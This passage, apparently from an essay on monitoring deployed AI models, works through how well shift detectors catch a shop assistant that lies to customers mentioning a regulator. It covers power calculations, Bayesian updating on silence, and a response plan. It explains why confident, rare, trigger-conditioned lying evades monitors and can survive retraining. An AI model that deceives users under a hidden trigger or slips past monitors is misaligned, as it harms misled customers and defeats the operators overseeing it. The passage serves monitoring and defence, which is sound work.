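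Even a perfect estimator would struggle to detect the change, because messages about a regulator are rare. If the shop used 2,500 replies to train the estimator and the other 2,500 to set the threshold, the simple formula that Amoukou and colleagues use for w_n would give a margin of about 2.7 percentage points. The share of replies flagged would then have to rise by more than 5.4 points to trigger an alarm, however long the monitor ran. Messages about a regulator can raise it by at most 0.5 points. By the same formula, the shop would need about 295,000 labelled replies to detect a rise that small. Other formulas give smaller margins, but they wouldn't help an estimator that doesn't flag these messages.

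The Detectron doesn't need examples of errors, which makes it more promising for misbehaviour that nobody has seen. But it may respond the same way to an honest assistant as to a lying one. If the test requests don't settle how to answer messages about a regulator, a second model can learn to disagree with an honest assistant, by lying, as easily as with a dishonest one. It would be worth testing whether models trained on honest answers tend to stay honest on new topics, since that would make it easier to disagree with a liar.

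The Detectron would also be hard to use in practice. It compares classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers, and it counts two refusals as agreement even if one contains a lie. It also requires retraining, which the shop can't do with a rented model. A batch of 50 messages, which was enough for good results in the table, would include a message about a regulator only 22% of the time.

Other refinements may remove the most important alarms. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a detector for models of tabular data that raises an alarm only when two tests agree, one for a shift and one for a drop in the model's confidence. Adding the second test increased the share of harmless shifts that correctly triggered no alarm from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. This is a very good trade for ordinary errors, which often come with low confidence. But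 if an assistant lies with its usual confidence, the second test will cancel a correct alarm.

### What silence is worth

How much an operator should learn from silence depends on how likely the monitor was to raise an alarm if misbehaviour had begun. Let p be the probability she gave to this before looking at the monitor. By Bayes' rule, the probability after no alarm is

p(1 − power) / [p(1 − power) + (1 − p)(1 − false-alarm rate)]

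Suppose p is 10%. The first row of the table uses the earlier example of a shift of 1 in 100,000 and a sample of 10,000 requests, where the best possible detector has a power of 14.5%. In the last row, harmless changes also set off the alarm, as they often do in practice.

| Chance of an alarm if misbehaviour has begun | Chance of an alarm if it hasn't | Probability of misbehaviour after silence | After an alarm |
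|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 5% | 9.1% | 24% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 90% | 50% | 2.2% | 17% |

If the weak monitor raises no alarm, the probability falls only from 10% to 9.1%. The absence of an alarm from the strong monitor is real evidence, but reaching 90% power for a shift of 1 in 100,000 takes at least 190,000 requests, or nearly four days of the shop's traffic. Any detector that doesn't know the trigger will need far more. The last row shows that harmless drift reduces the evidential value of an alarm more than that of its absence.

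Operators can overestimate their monitor's power. When Kore and colleagues gradually raised the share of men among the patients, their detector needed a 40% increase to reach significance with 4,000 images. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. A small clinic running the same software could get no alarm despite a large change in its patients. Operators can measure power by repeatedly mixing a known share of unusual messages into a copy of normal traffic and counting the alarms. The result applies only to the kinds of message they mixed in.

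A long period without an alarm can be more convincing than a short one. If the weak monitor's results were independent from one window to the next, ten windows without an alarm would lower the probability from 10% to 3.7%. But a monitor whose features leave out a trigger will miss it every time. If there is an even chance that any misbehaviour would be of a kind the monitor can't detect, no number of windows without an alarm can lower the probability below about 5.3%, because they are evidence only against the kind it can detect.

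The calculation also covers only whether misbehaviour has begun. If no customer has mentioned a regulator yet, the monitor correctly raises no alarm, even though the assistant will lie to customers who do mention one.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is most useful for showing an operator where to look. The shop's assistant gives false information in 0.2% of all replies, so a random sample of ten has a 2% chance of including a false one. Among replies to messages about a regulator, the rate is 40%, and the chance rises to 99.4%. An analyst who reads the messages that triggered the alarm, notices that they mention a regulator, and has a lawyer check ten of the replies will almost certainly find the problem.

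The analyst should first rule out ordinary causes of an alarm, such as a change in the logging software or a new version of the model. If an internal monitor raises an alarm but the outputs haven't changed, Badea and colleagues recommend checking the data's origin and processing, and withdrawing the model only if there is further evidence. Somebody should read some replies whether or not there is an alarm, because a polite lie barely changes output statistics.

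If the new messages have something in common, the shop can run them through the assistant again, once as written and once without the sentence that contains it. If removing the mention of a regulator also stops the false claims, the shop has found the trigger condition. If the agent can issue refunds or delete files, the shop should run this test on a copy without access to real accounts.

While the test is under way, the shop can have its staff handle messages that mention a regulator, about 250 of the 50,000 a day, and leave the rest to the assistant. Even if the alarm came from the weak monitor, which leaves a 24% chance that 100 customers a day are being misled, this would spare an expected 24 customers a day. The precaution would be much more disruptive if the analyst couldn't tell which messages had caused the alarm, because the shop would have to restrict the assistant's work more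 broadly.

Two quick fixes can make things worse. Adding the new traffic to the reference data makes the trigger look normal from then on. Retraining the model on good answers may leave the misbehaviour in place under the trigger, as happened in the experiments on conditional misalignment.

The shop should settle all this before the first alarm, including who reads the messages, how soon, and which tasks to take away from the assistant in the meantime. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticizes recent detectors of harmful shift, including the one by Amoukou and colleagues, for lacking a response procedure.

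It also needs a rule for giving those tasks back. If a lawyer checks 60 replies to messages about a regulator and finds no false claims, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate of false claims is below about 5%. At 250 messages a day, that could still mean 12 misled customers daily. Checking 300 replies, a little more than one day's worth, and finding no false claims would lower the limit to 1%, or two or three customers a day.
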